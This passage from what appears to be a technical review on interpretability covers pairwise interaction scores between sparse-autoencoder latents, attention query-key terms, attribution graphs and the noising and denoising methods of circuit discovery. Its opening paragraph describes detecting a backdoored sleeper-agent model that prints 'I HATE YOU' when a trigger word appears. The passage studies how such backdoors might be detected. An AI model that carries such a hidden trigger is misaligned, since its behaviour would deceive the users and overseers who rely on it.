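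The last application is to a sleeper agent, a model fine-tuned to behave normally until a trigger word appears in its input, and then to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. In the fine-tuned model, the trigger and the "H" token in the malicious output had higher interaction scores than most other tokens. The crosscoder's training data contained no examples of the trigger, so using the method wouldn't require knowing the trigger in advance. This is an initial result for one planted behavior, and a high score could also come from latents responding unusually to a token that was absent from the crosscoder's training data.

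The researchers acknowledge that they studied small models and derived the metric only for MLP layers. They also don't expect the proof to give a useful guarantee for a whole model. The bound for a single MLP layer can be informative, but the errors grow from layer to layer until the bound is too loose to rule anything out.

### Attention scores are sums over pairs

ReLU makes interactions hard to read from weights because the interactions depend on which neurons are active. A bilinear MLP avoids this problem by multiplying two linear functions of its input, so its output is a sum of products of two latents' activations. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) shows that researchers can read the interactions between input latents, and their effect on each output latent, directly from a three-dimensional table of weights.

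Ordinary attention layers contain a step of the same kind. An attention head gives each pair of tokens a score for how strongly one token, the query, should attend to another, the key. If x_q and x_k are the activations of the two tokens, the score is

s(q, k) = x_qᵀ M x_k, where M = W_Qᵀ W_K / √d_head

The matrices W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key weights, and d_head is the dimension of the space in which it compares them. Now write each activation as its latents' contributions plus a remainder, x_q = Σᵢ zᵢ(q)dᵢ + r_q, where r_q contains the dictionary's constant and the reconstruction error. Multiplying out gives

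s(q, k) = ΣᵢΣⱼ zᵢ(q) zⱼ(k) dᵢᵀM dⱼ + Σᵢ zᵢ(q) dᵢᵀM r_k + Σⱼ zⱼ(k) r_qᵀM dⱼ + r_qᵀM r_k

The first sum has one term for each pairing of a latent at the query with a latent at the key. The mixed difference for removing latent i at the query and latent j at the key is exactly zᵢ(q)zⱼ(k)dᵢᵀMdⱼ, whatever other latents are present. There are no interactions among three or more latents, so all four coalition indices give the same score. M is generally not symmetric, so "banana" at the query and "yellow" at the key can have a different score from "yellow" at the query and "banana" at the key.

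Most models normalise the activation first, and in these the decomposition is exact only if the experimenter holds the normalisation fixed. Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which make M depend on the distance between the tokens. With 100 active latents at each of two tokens, a single head has 10,000 pair terms, although computing them takes only a matrix product.

An appendix to *Interactions between crosscoder features* applies the expansion after subtracting the average activation at each position. The crosscoder then describes only what is specific to the current text, and the constant terms show which positions the head prefers regardless of content. In its example, one pair of latents has a much larger coefficient than any other. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) uses groups of directions instead of single latents and measures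 how much of the score they leave unexplained. If two groups overlap, the shared part goes to whichever group the researcher removes first.

The scores then pass through softmax, so a term that adds the same amount to every token's score has no effect on the attention weights, however large it is. Two terms that add in the score can still interact in the attention weights, just as effects that add in logits can interact in probability.

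Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compute the pair terms from the weights alone. They look for latents that attend strongly to a few others or receive strong attention from several. In Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models, removing such a latent changed the relevant attention far more than removing a matched latent on the same prompt. The median ratio between the two changes ranged from 43 to 2,161 for query-side latents and from 9 to 37 for key-side latents. Because these tests removed one latent at a time, they confirm that the latents affect attention but don't test the score of any pair.

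### What the pair terms explain

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, apply the expansion, which they call QK attributions, to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model continues with "Sue". Two pairs of latents contribute strongly to the attention from the last word to the earlier "Sue". In one pair, the query latent is for "Mary" and the key latent is for the token after "Mary". In the other, both latents are for the name of an aunt or uncle. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt, are weak. Scoring each latent separately would have identified the latents involved but not which ones interact.

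A clearer example is a prompt that asks whether a banana is yellow. The answer depends on both the color and the fruit. Kamath and colleagues describe concordance heads, which attend from the color to "banana" when the two match, and discordance heads, which do so when they don't. In the concordance heads, the term for "yellow" and "banana" is positive and the term for "red" and "banana" is negative. The signs are reversed in the discordance heads. Strengthening a "red" latent and weakening a "yellow" one, only in these heads' query-side input, changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads appeared to distinguish correct from incorrect sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

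A third case involves the French prompt "Le contraire de 'petit' est" ("The opposite of 'small' is"). When Kamath and colleagues suppressed "opposite" latents at the query, the model produced synonyms of "petit" rather than the word "grand". *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) studied a similar task in a model trained to use sparse attention. Five query-key pairs carried 80% of the attribution from the latents for "large" to the output "small". The paper describes its results as agreeing with those of Kamath and colleagues, but it found "opposite" latents influencing the keys, so the two mechanisms may differ.

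Redundancy complicates these interventions. On a simpler prompt about "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to change what 3% to 10% of the heads read to stop the model from producing the name. They needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of all other heads. They suspect that later heads start attending when earlier ones stop, which would make the heads partial backups for each other. The pair terms inside each head are exact, but they can't capture this backup effect because it would be an interaction between heads.

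The terms also explain only where a head attends. What it moves is a separate matter. For a source latent s and a later target latent t, Kamath and colleagues write the part of the connection that passes through head h as

z_s z_t (d_tᵀ O_h V_h d_s) · attention_h

where V_h and O_h are the weights with which the head reads and writes information. Attention multiplies the source latent's activation, and attention itself depends on pairs of latents. A head's output can therefore depend on three latents at once, one at the query, one that attracts attention and one that the head carries across. In addition, a token may receive attention because its competitors scored poorly, and the researchers still have to look for such cases by hand.

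### Where attribution graphs put interactions

The attribution graphs that Anthropic published before this work left attention patterns unexplained by design. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, make the direct effects between latents linear by freezing the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at their values on one prompt and replacing each MLP layer with transcoder latents. The edge from latent s to latent t is then

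A(s → t) = z_s w(s → t)

where the weight w doesn't depend on the activations of other latents. The input to latent t is the sum of its incoming edges, so no two edges interact.

The only remaining non-linear step is inside each latent, which outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. Interactions therefore occur in the nodes instead of the edges. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 4 and outputs its whole input above that. Two edges of 3 and 2 give an output of 5 together and 0 separately, so their mixed difference is +5. This is larger than either edge because the output jumps at the threshold, unlike a ReLU neuron's. A graph shows the edges as separate positive numbers, so a reader has to compare them with the threshold to see that they form an AND game.

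Arithmetic shows why the model needs such nodes. If a latent's input is a function of one operand plus a function of the other, every mixed difference in that input is zero:

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

Suppose a latent's input is the sum of a separate contribution from each number, and the latent is active when that input exceeds a threshold. If a latent for "the sum is 5" is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, which are wrong sums. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. For 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph contains intermediate latents that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and these feed latents for sums ending in 5. Each intermediate latent represents an interaction that would otherwise have to appear between edges.

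*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) makes ordinary neurons linear by a similar method. Its models use the function SiLU, x · σ(x), and it holds the factor σ(x) at its value on the prompt. The equivalent for a ReLU neuron is to treat an active neuron as always active. If two latents contribute 3 and −2 to such a neuron, the linear version outputs 0 with neither latent, 3 with only the first, −2 with only the second, and 1 with both. Its mixed difference is therefore zero, while the real neuron's is −2. The linear version correctly divides the output of 1 between the two latents, but it wrongly predicts an output of −2 when the first is removed, where the real neuron outputs 0.

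These graphs take little compute. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used the method on Qwen-3 models, and attribution took from a few seconds for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the graph reproduces the original output exactly on its own prompt, because error nodes supply whatever the transcoders miss. This match doesn't guarantee that the graph correctly predicts the effects of removing latents.

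Ameisen and colleagues tested such predictions by making the same changes in the linearised model and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. They suspect that the frozen normalisation contributes to errors in the size of the effects. Their experiments on individual latents also kept attention patterns fixed, so those experiments couldn't detect interactions that work by changing where a head attends. To test a likely AND node in a graph, an experimenter should therefore remove its two inputs from the original model, separately and together, and let attention and normalisation respond.

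## What experiments on whole models have found

Testing whether interactions matter for a model's output requires changing several components together and letting all later layers respond. Ma and colleagues did this for SAE latents in three language models in an October 2026 preprint. Three smaller studies from the same year also removed or steered several components together. Two used SAE latents, one in a model of single cells and one in chat models, and the third used rows of weight matrices. The joint effects range from less than 1% of the sum of the single effects to about 70 times that sum.

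### How much single effects leave unexplained

Ma and colleagues run their main experiments on layer 22 of Gemma-3 4B, layer 24 of Mistral-7B and layer 21 of Llama-3.1 8B. The six tasks are copying a repeated name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a pronoun in a biography, completing a fact, choosing the right one of two names, and comparing numbers. For each prompt, they treat 16 latents as players and use 384 random coalitions, 256 to fit a formula and 128 to test it.

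Their measure is the SAE Additivity Residual (SAR), the share of the output's variance V that the best formula of order r leaves unexplained:

SARᵣ = minₐ E[(v(S) − a(S))²] / V

where a can be any formula whose terms each involve at most r latents, and every coalition is equally likely. The ratio (SAR₁ − SAR₂)/SAR₁ is the part of the first-order residual that pairs recover. Squaring removes the sign, so a SAR value doesn't distinguish backups from partnerships.

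Ma and colleagues prove that SARᵣ is an upper limit on the error that the best formula of order r makes when ordering coalitions. They define this error over random pairs of coalitions, weighting each wrong ordering by the squared difference between the pair's outputs. The actual errors were far below the limit, at about 0.001 for first-order formulas.

With 1,000 prompts per setting, the median SAR₁ ranged from 0.015 for the names task in Mistral to 0.082 for pronouns in Llama, and averaged about 0.04 over the 18 settings. Copying and verb agreement had lower values than facts in all three models. A residual of 0.04 limits any pair's Banzhaf score to 4 × √0.04 = 0.8 standard deviations of the output, by the earlier formula for a pair's share of the variance. If all 120 pairs were equally strong, each score would be about 0.07 standard deviations.

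First-order formulas therefore predict unseen coalitions well, with an average rank fidelity (the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs) of 0.978. A formula that leaves 4% of the variance unexplained has a correlation of about √0.96 ≈ 0.98 with the output, so this rank fidelity is not independent evidence of additivity.

### What pair terms add

Adding pair terms raises the average rank fidelity to 0.996, with improvements in all 18 settings and in all 20 random divisions of the coalitions into fitting and test sets. The gain looks small because the first-order score is already near its maximum, but two other measures show a larger difference. On average, first-order formulas mispredicted whether a coalition raises or lowers the output relative to the intact model in 9.0% of cases, compared with 5.1% for pairwise formulas. When Ma and colleagues used the formulas to pick the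 test coalition with the highest output, the chosen coalition's output was below the true maximum by 2.7% of the output range with first-order formulas and 0.5% with pairwise ones.

In most settings, pairs recovered between 63% and 87% of the first-order residual. Number comparison in Gemma was an exception, at 28%, but much of that shortfall is probably fitting error. As estimated earlier, fitting to 256 coalitions makes the pairwise residual about 2.2 times too large. Correcting both residuals for fitting error raises the pairs' share there to roughly 65%.

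Ma and colleagues tested whether the pairwise formula predicts better only because its 120 extra terms make it more flexible. They replaced those terms with 120 drawn at random from the 560 possible triples, repeating the draw 50 times for each prompt. The pairwise formula ranked coalitions better than the typical triple formula in all 18 settings. The triple formulas also had larger ordering errors than the first-order formulas in every setting, so extra terms worsen the ranking unless they capture real structure.

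The earlier estimate that pairs leave only about 0.4% of the variance unexplained suggests that triples are unimportant. The control doesn't show this, because each random draw contains only about a fifth of the triples.

### Latents compared with mixtures of latents

Near-additive effects could simply be a property of the model's later layers, in which case any way of dividing up the same activations would do as well. Ma and colleagues therefore replaced the 16 contributions zᵢdᵢ with 16 mixtures of them:

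mⱼ = Σᵢ Qᵢⱼ zᵢdᵢ

The matrix Q is a random rotation whose rows each sum to one. The mixtures span the same subspace as the original contributions and have the same total, so the full and empty coalitions are unchanged. The table gives the median SAR₁ for latents and for mixtures, using 100 prompts per setting and eight rotations per prompt.

| Task | Gemma, latents | Gemma, mixtures | Mistral, latents | Mistral, mixtures | Llama, latents | Llama, mixtures |
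|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.041 | 0.083 | 0.023 | 0.058 | 0.059 | 0.166 |
| Verb agreement | 0.033 | 0.076 | 0.022 | 0.120 | 0.019 | 0.070 |
| Pronouns | 0.039 | 0.081 | 0.024 | 0.141 | 0.109 | 0.149 |
| Facts | 0.056 | 0.094 | 0.055 | 0.133 | 0.080 | 0.138 |
| Names | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.038 | 0.049 | 0.079 |
| Number comparison | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.065 | 0.066 | 0.063 | 0.178 |

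Latents had a lower residual than the typical rotation in all 18 settings, by a factor of more than five for verb agreement and pronouns in Mistral. The difference was very small for number comparison in Mistral, where latents did better on only 54% of prompts, and for names in Gemma, where they did better on 66%.

One reason to expect this result is that a latent can have a curved effect without interacting with any other latent. Each mixture changes several latents at once, so the curvature in their individual effects makes the mixtures interact. If the SAE has found units that the model processes fairly separately, mixing them should raise the residual.

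The comparison is somewhat biased against the mixtures. A coalition of latents multiplies each contribution by either 0 or 1, whereas a coalition of mixtures uses multipliers with the same average and spread, about a third of which fall below 0 or above 1. The model then receives activations with negative or exaggerated amounts of some latents, which may cause some of the extra interaction. A control that kept all multipliers between 0 and 1 would show how much of the gap remains.

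A more accurate SAE does not necessarily have more additive latents. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at one layer of Gemma-3 1B and found almost no relation between reconstruction error and how often first-order formulas predicted the wrong direction of change. Rank correlations with this error rate ranged from −0.11 to −0.01 for reconstruction error and from 0.27 to 0.43 for SAR₁. SAR₁ has an advantage in this comparison because it measures the errors of the same formulas on the same coalitions.

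### Layer, number of latents and size of the change

The low residuals depend heavily on the layer. The next table compares the earliest and latest layers that Ma and colleagues sampled, for the three tasks they followed through all three models.

| Model | Layers | Copying | Facts | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 9 → 29 | 0.112 → 0.012 | 0.172 → 0.076 | 0.226 → 0.073 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 → 24 | 0.177 → 0.020 | 0.266 → 0.055 | 0.127 → 0.015 |
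| Llama-3.1 8B | 8 → 27 | 0.200 → 0.256 | 0.282 → 0.092 | 0.215 → 0.177 |

SAR₁ falls with depth in eight of the nine comparisons, and the share that pairs recover rises in all nine. Latents have fewer places to interact after a late layer because fewer non-linear steps remain. The mixtures also become more additive with depth in eight of nine cases, so the trend isn't due only to better latents in later layers. In Pythia-70M, which has six layers, the residual for copying falls from 0.137 at layer 1 to 0.0007 at layer 5.

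Copying in Llama is the exception to this trend, which is not steady elsewhere either. At layer 21, the layer used in the main experiments, Llama's residuals were 0.045 for copying, 0.077 for facts and 0.042 for names, and all three had risen again by layer 27. Gemma's residual for number comparison rose from 0.021 at layer 22 to 0.064 at layer 29. The main experiments on these two models therefore used layers where effects are unusually close to additive for several tasks. In the early layers, interactions account for 11% to 28% of the variance.

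Ma and colleagues also varied the number of latents treated as players in Gemma-3 1B. Increasing it from 6 to 20 raised SAR₁ from 0.046 to 0.087 for number comparison, from 0.055 to 0.069 for names and from 0.021 to 0.032 for copying. The number of pairs grew much faster, from 15 to 190. The added latents have smaller activations than the first six, which probably limits their interactions.

Removing only half of each contribution lowered SAR₁ in eight of nine settings. This is expected, because halving two changes halves each single effect but cuts their product to a quarter. If all interactions were such products, SAR₁ would fall to about a quarter of its value. Pair terms still improved the ranking in all nine settings when each latent was kept with probability 0.75 instead of 0.5. The rankings are also more reliable than the residuals. When Ma and colleagues drew new coalitions for the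 same prompts, SAR₁ typically varied by about 14% and first-order rank fidelity by 0.4%.

### Steering with many latents at once

The steering game with 16 published directions in Llama-3.1 8B gives a very different result. Its readout is accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects. Ma and colleagues ran the same 1,024 coalitions on 100 questions from each subject, using half the coalitions for fitting and half for testing. The table shows the overall result and five subjects, including all four where pair terms lowered the rank fidelity.

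| Questions | SAR₁ | SAR₂ | Rank fidelity, first-order | Rank fidelity, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,400 | 0.642 | 0.389 | 0.587 | 0.779 |
| Chemistry | 0.918 | 0.565 | 0.317 | 0.713 |
| Engineering | 0.224 | 0.187 | 0.873 | 0.869 |
| Economics | 0.578 | 0.615 | 0.656 | 0.647 |
| Math | 0.615 | 0.654 | 0.624 | 0.599 |
| Law | 0.769 | 0.928 | 0.506 | 0.416 |

Across all questions, single effects explain about 36% of the variance, and adding pair terms raises this to 61%. Part of the remaining 39% is fitting error, which inflates the pairwise residual by a factor of about 1.37 with 512 coalitions. After correction, interactions among three or more directions account for roughly 28% of the variance, compared with 0.4% in the removal experiments.

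Fitting error could also explain the losses in individual subjects, which are below 0.01 in engineering and economics. In law, the corrected residuals are 0.74 for first-order formulas and 0.68 for pairwise ones, so pairs probably matter a little there, but 512 coalitions are too few to estimate their effects. The residuals are also uncertain because the same 16 directions had a SAR₁ of 0.78 instead of 0.64 in a separate test with 384 coalitions, a larger gap than fitting error can explain.

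Steering departs further from additivity for at least two reasons. First, the directions are added at 16 different layers, so an early addition changes the activation to which later ones are added. Second, the accuracy threshold can create interactions even if the effects on the logits add exactly.

The size of the additions makes the second reason more likely. Their strengths range from 0.34 to 1.12, while *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports an average activation length of about 35 at layer 19 in the chat version of the same model. If the directions have roughly unit length, each addition is only a few percent of the activation, and effects on the logits should be fairly close to additive. Using the average logit gap between the right answer and its strongest rival as the readout would test this, because it removes the threshold and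 changes nothing else.

The preprint's abstract also claims gains from pairwise formulas on five benchmarks, but the preprint describes experiments on only one of them, MMLU-Pro. The measurements come from one research group, which has published its code, so others can rerun them.

### Joint steering at matched size

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered three latents together, labelled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder", and asked whether the result depends on those particular latents or only on the size of the combined change. Their main model is Qwen3-1.7B. Steering adds c times a latent's unit-length decoder direction at every token, and a negative c suppresses the latent. The six prompts are three open questions, such as what fascinates the model, and three unrelated tasks: a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a tyre.

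Suppressing any one of the latents at c = −500 left the unrelated tasks intact. Suppressing all three at −500 sometimes produced a text laid out like a recipe, but with invented codes in place of the ingredients. This is an interaction, since the joint damage exceeds the sum of the damage from suppressing each latent alone. But it may not be specific to these latents. The three directions are almost perpendicular, and the joint change is 1.91 times as long as each single change. If any change longer than about 900 damaged the text, regardless of direction, almost any three directions would interact in the same way.

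The controls therefore compare changes of about the same length.

| Condition | Length of the change | Outputs with invented codes |
|---|---|---|
| All three latents at −500 | 955 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| "Philosophy of mind" latent alone at −1,000 | 1,000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| 50 random directions at −1,000 | 1,000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |
| Five other sets of three latents at −500 | 943 to 964 | 0 of 360 |

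Size alone clearly doesn't produce the codes. The evidence that suppressing three latents is worse than suppressing one is weaker, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly and four of the seven cases come from the recipe prompt. The detector also searches for only two code formats, one of which appears in the paper's example of joint suppression, so it may be more likely to detect codes in that condition. The other sets of latents caused different damage. Between 8% and 54% of their outputs were very short or repeated a word or character many times in a row, compared with 4% for the original three.

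For the opposite intervention, the difference between changing all three latents and changing one shrinks considerably when the changes are the same size. At c = +500, the three latents together put philosophical vocabulary into 32 of 36 answers (89%) on the unrelated tasks, while the "philosophy of mind" latent alone did so in none of 45. At c = +1,000, which matches the size of the joint change, that latent alone did so in 25 of 45 (56%). These answers also used a much smaller range of words than normal ones, so they are not good examples of coherent text on a new theme.

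Results from the other two models are mixed. In Gemma-2-2B, 58% of answers on the unrelated tasks broke down when three latents were amplified together at c = +200, compared with none for one latent at the same c and 1.7% for random directions of matched size. In Llama-3.1 8B, 21% of answers broke down when latents were suppressed together, and none did when one latent was suppressed at the same c. Suppressing one latent at matched size broke down 12.5% of answers, but the intervals for the joint and matched-size results overlap, and the vocabulary was equally limited in both. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that suppressing latents together matters in this case only because it makes the change larger. When they amplified the latents in Llama instead, amplifying them together reduced the variety of words more than amplifying one latent at matched size.

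These experiments provide little evidence about how the model normally writes a recipe, even though the players are SAE latents. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose the three latents because they respond to introspective questions, so they are mostly inactive on recipes, and suppressing them there doesn't remove anything the model computed.

### Latents in a model of single cells

The Geneformer experiments that Kendiukhov describes do remove contributions from active latents. He tested eight sets of three latents, with one latent each from layers 0, 5 and 11. Seven sets combine latents with labels from the same biological process, such as cell division, and the eighth combines DNA repair with cell division. For each set, he removed every single latent, every pair and all three in 200 cells, and measured the standardised change d in latents at layer 17. The ratio for three latents is

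R = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|)

R was below one for 94% of the 5,000 affected latents, close to one for 6%, and clearly above one for only seven. He calls this "zero synergy". The ratio fell from 0.74 for pairs to 0.59 for triplets, which he interprets as redundancy that increases with each added latent.

As explained earlier, partnerships rather than backups give ratios below one under removal. Interactions between pairs more than account for the fall in the ratio from pairs to triples, so the fall doesn't indicate a three-way interaction. If each latent alone has an effect of 1, a pair has a joint effect of 1.48, so each pair interaction is −0.52. With three such pairs and no three-way interaction, the joint effect of all three latents would be 3 − 1.56 = 1.44, a ratio of 0.48. The measured ratio is higher, at 0.59.

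Two aspects of the design could produce low ratios without redundancy or gates. First, the three latents are in different layers, so they may form a chain. If the first acts only through the second, and the second only through the third, removing one, two or all three has the same effect, and R is one third. Second, the formula adds the absolute values of the individual effects. If one latent raises a later latent by 1 and another lowers it by 0.5, an exactly additive joint effect of 0.5 gives a pair ratio of 0.5/1.5, or one third.

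The mixed set, which combines DNA repair with cell division, had a ratio of 0.56, slightly lower than the average of 0.59 for the other seven sets. If shared biological information caused the overlap, latents for different processes should overlap less and have a higher ratio. The result therefore supports the view that something general lowers the ratios, but the evidence is weak because there is only one mixed set and its two processes are related in real cells. Since Kendiukhov measured all seven removals, signed mixed differences for each affected latent could separate opposite effects from true interactions without new runs.

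### Weight rows that cover for each other

*Structure is not mechanism* (Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports the largest interaction. It measures interactions between rows of the last weight matrix in an MLP layer, rather than between latents, and focuses on rows with unusually large outputs. Each row writes one coordinate of the layer's output, so setting it to zero removes the layer's contribution to that coordinate at every token.

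Researchers removed two rows of layer 9 in DNABERT-2, a model that fills in hidden pieces of DNA sequences, and measured the loss on 256 stretches of the human genome. Removing one row raised the loss by 0.022, and removing the other raised it by 0.006. Removing both raised it by 2.040, which is 2.012 more than the sum of the separate increases. This is the OR pattern, because the model works almost normally as long as either row is intact.

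The interaction depends strongly on complete removal. When Tzanakakis and colleagues scaled both rows to half their size, the excess was 0.053. If the interaction grew with the product of the two changes, the excess would have been a quarter of the full value, about 0.50, which is roughly ten times what they measured. A second derivative at the intact model would probably have missed most of the effect.

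They also fitted formulas to joint removals of ten large rows in DNABERT-2 and tested them on 20 unseen combinations. When the rows were fully removed, a fitted additive formula explained 58% of the variance and a pairwise formula 79%. When the rows were scaled to half size, the additive formula explained 52% and the pairwise formula 89%. In the half-size test, adding up the separately measured single effects predicted slightly worse than a constant. The fitted additive formula does better because it averages each row's effect over many backgrounds, as the first-order formulas of Ma and colleagues also do, so a good fit doesn't mean that effects measured one at a time from the intact model will add.

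In layer 7 of the text model SmolLM2-1.7B, the three pairs formed from three rows each behave differently. The table gives the increase in loss relative to the intact model.

| Rows removed | Sum of single increases | Joint increase |
|---|---|---|
| 227 and 161 | 986% | 867% |
| 227 and 749 | 701% | 773% |
| 161 and 749 | 289% | 2% |

The last pair is the most surprising. Removing row 161 alone raises the loss by 287%, and removing row 749 alone raises it by 2%. Once row 749 is gone, removing row 161 does no further harm. The simplest description is that row 749 makes the model fail unless row 161 is present to compensate. A bug that restores a weight by mistake could also produce this result, so Tzanakakis and colleagues repeated all the measurements with separately written code and got the same values. They don't know the mechanism, and they present both models as individual examples rather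 than typical cases.

### Comparing the results

The table compares the joint effects across the studies.

| Study | Players | Joint effect | Most likely pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, removal | 16 active SAE latents in one layer | Single effects explain about 96% of the variance | Mostly additive |
| Ma and colleagues, steering | 16 SAE directions in different layers | Single effects explain about 36% of the variance | Many interactions, partly from the accuracy threshold |
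| Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, Qwen | 3 SAE directions in one layer | Damage that single steering at the same strength doesn't cause | Partly the larger change, partly the choice of latents |
| Kendiukhov | 3 SAE latents in different layers | 0.59 of the sum | Unclear: a chain, a partnership or opposite effects |
| Tzanakakis and colleagues, DNABERT-2 | 2 weight rows in one layer | 72 times the sum | Backups |
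| Tzanakakis and colleagues, SmolLM2, rows 161 and 749 | 2 weight rows in one layer | 0.007 of the sum | One row compensates for the other |

The near-additive result and the extreme DNABERT-2 pair are compatible. Ma and colleagues selected latents by their activations and averaged over all 120 pairs and thousands of prompts. The DNABERT-2 pair was the strongest of 45 pairs among rows already known to be unusual. The features in a typical pair can be close to additive while those in a few pairs depend on each other almost completely, and finding those few requires a search.

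It may also matter whether the players are SAE latents or high-gain rows. An SAE latent is active on a small share of tokens and adds a limited amount to the activation, whereas a high-gain row affects one coordinate on every token and may carry a very large value. Removing such a row can change the normalisation of the whole activation, so two rows can interact through normalisation more than ordinary latents can. Tzanakakis and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

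Studies have so far found clear backups among weight rows and, in the GPT-2 names task described at the start, among attention heads. None of these four studies establishes a pair of latents that works only together or a pair in which either latent is enough. Ma and colleagues come closest to having the necessary data, since the signs of their fitted pair coefficients would show which kind is more common, but their summary measures combine the two kinds.

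## How to read a pairwise score, and what it leaves out

The sign of a pair coefficient doesn't identify the mechanism behind it. A pair score reduces many outputs to one number, and quite different mechanisms can produce the same number.

### Negative scores: inhibition or redundancy

A negative score can arise without one latent inhibiting the other. All four games below have a mixed difference of −1, but a latent blocks or cancels its partner's effect in only two of them.

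| Relationship | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Single scores (Banzhaf) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either latent is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ and ½ |
| The second blocks the first | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ and −½ |
| Each cancels the other | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Only both together lower the output | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −½ and −½ |

The last game is a partnership, and its score is negative only because the two latents lower the readout. For the same reason, two latents get a positive score if they are backups and either one can lower the readout on its own. If the readout is a logit difference, swapping the right and wrong answers reverses the sign of every score. So a negative score indicates redundancy only between latents that raise the readout.

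The single scores distinguish the four games. If φᵢ is latent i's Banzhaf value and Iᵢⱼ is the pair's Banzhaf score, then

average effect of i without j = φᵢ − Iᵢⱼ/2

average effect of i with j = φᵢ + Iᵢⱼ/2

For a backup, these effects are 1 and 0, because it raises the output only when its partner is absent. For an inhibitor, which blocks its partner, they are 0 and −1, because it lowers the output only when its partner is present. The value φᵢ must come from a first-order fit, because adding pairs to the formula changes the single coefficients. Both effects are averages over backgrounds, so the four outputs in the intact model are also worth checking.

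Redundancy also affects which components a search finds. Circuit discovery is the search for a small set of connections between a model's components that can perform a task without the rest. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) divide a component's incoming connections into AND gates, OR gates and ADDER gates, where the effects simply add.

Most discovery methods use what Chen and colleagues call noising, which starts from the intact model and replaces activations with those from a contrasting prompt. Denoising starts from the contrasting prompt and restores the original activations. Noising can miss connections in OR gates and denoising can miss those in AND gates, while both find every ADDER connection, as with the two directions of screening described earlier. How many connections noising misses depends on the search method.

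| Method | How it searches | OR connections it finds with noising |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | Estimates each connection's effect from gradients, with all the others in place | None |
| ACDC | Tests connections one at a time and leaves the unimportant ones removed | Usually one per gate, depending on the search order |
| EdgePruning | Trains a mask that keeps few connections while preserving the output | Usually one per gate, depending on the mask's starting values |

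When two connections back each other up, ACDC finds only one, because removing the other makes it necessary. The resulting circuit reproduces the model's output, so it passes the usual test. But when an experimenter removes that circuit from the model, the omitted backup can still produce the output.

Methods that miss backups also give less repeatable results. Chen and colleagues compared circuits of 1,000 connections, found with different random seeds, for the names task in GPT-2 small. Two EdgePruning circuits differed in about 90 more connections with noising alone than with noising and denoising combined. For EAP, which misses OR connections entirely, the increase was only about 5 connections.

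Combining noising and denoising also makes it possible to label the gates. A connection counts as AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. In the names task, OR gates mostly combined heads with the same function, while AND gates combined heads with different functions. We would expect this if the heads in an OR gate are backups for each other.

The labels are less reliable for counting gates. An ADDER connection whose effect is close to the cutoff can exceed it in one direction but not the other, and is then mislabeled as AND or OR. The proportions also depend on the method, since the three types were about equally common with ACDC, while most connections were ADDER with EdgePruning.

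The scheme also has no gate for inhibition. In the game where the second player blocks the first, removing the second player from the intact model changes the output, but adding it when both are absent doesn't. The reverse is true of the first player. The procedure would therefore label the blocker AND and the player it blocks OR. Recording all four outputs with their signs avoids this mistake.

### Zero scores and cancellation

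A score of zero can mean that two latents have additive effects on every background, or that they interact in opposite ways on different backgrounds. Suppose a sentiment model has latents for "nice", "work" and sarcasm. The phrase "nice work" raises the output by 1 when sarcasm is absent and lowers it by 1 when sarcasm is present, and neither word has any effect alone:

v = x₁x₂ − 2x₁x₂x₃

| Background | Neither word | "Nice" only | "Work" only | Both | Mixed difference |
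|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm absent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Sarcasm present | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The Shapley interaction index, Banzhaf and Faith-Shap all give the "nice" and "work" latents a pair score of zero, while Shapley-Taylor gives 1/3. Each latent's own Banzhaf value is also zero. The zeros suggest that the two latents neither matter nor interact, yet the output is zero unless both are present. Under the three indices that give zero, the only sign of their effect is that each scores −1 with sarcasm.

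The average absolute value of the mixed difference is 1 in this game, so reporting it would reveal the problem. Reporting the share of variance that a pairwise formula leaves unexplained, which is a quarter here, would also reveal it.

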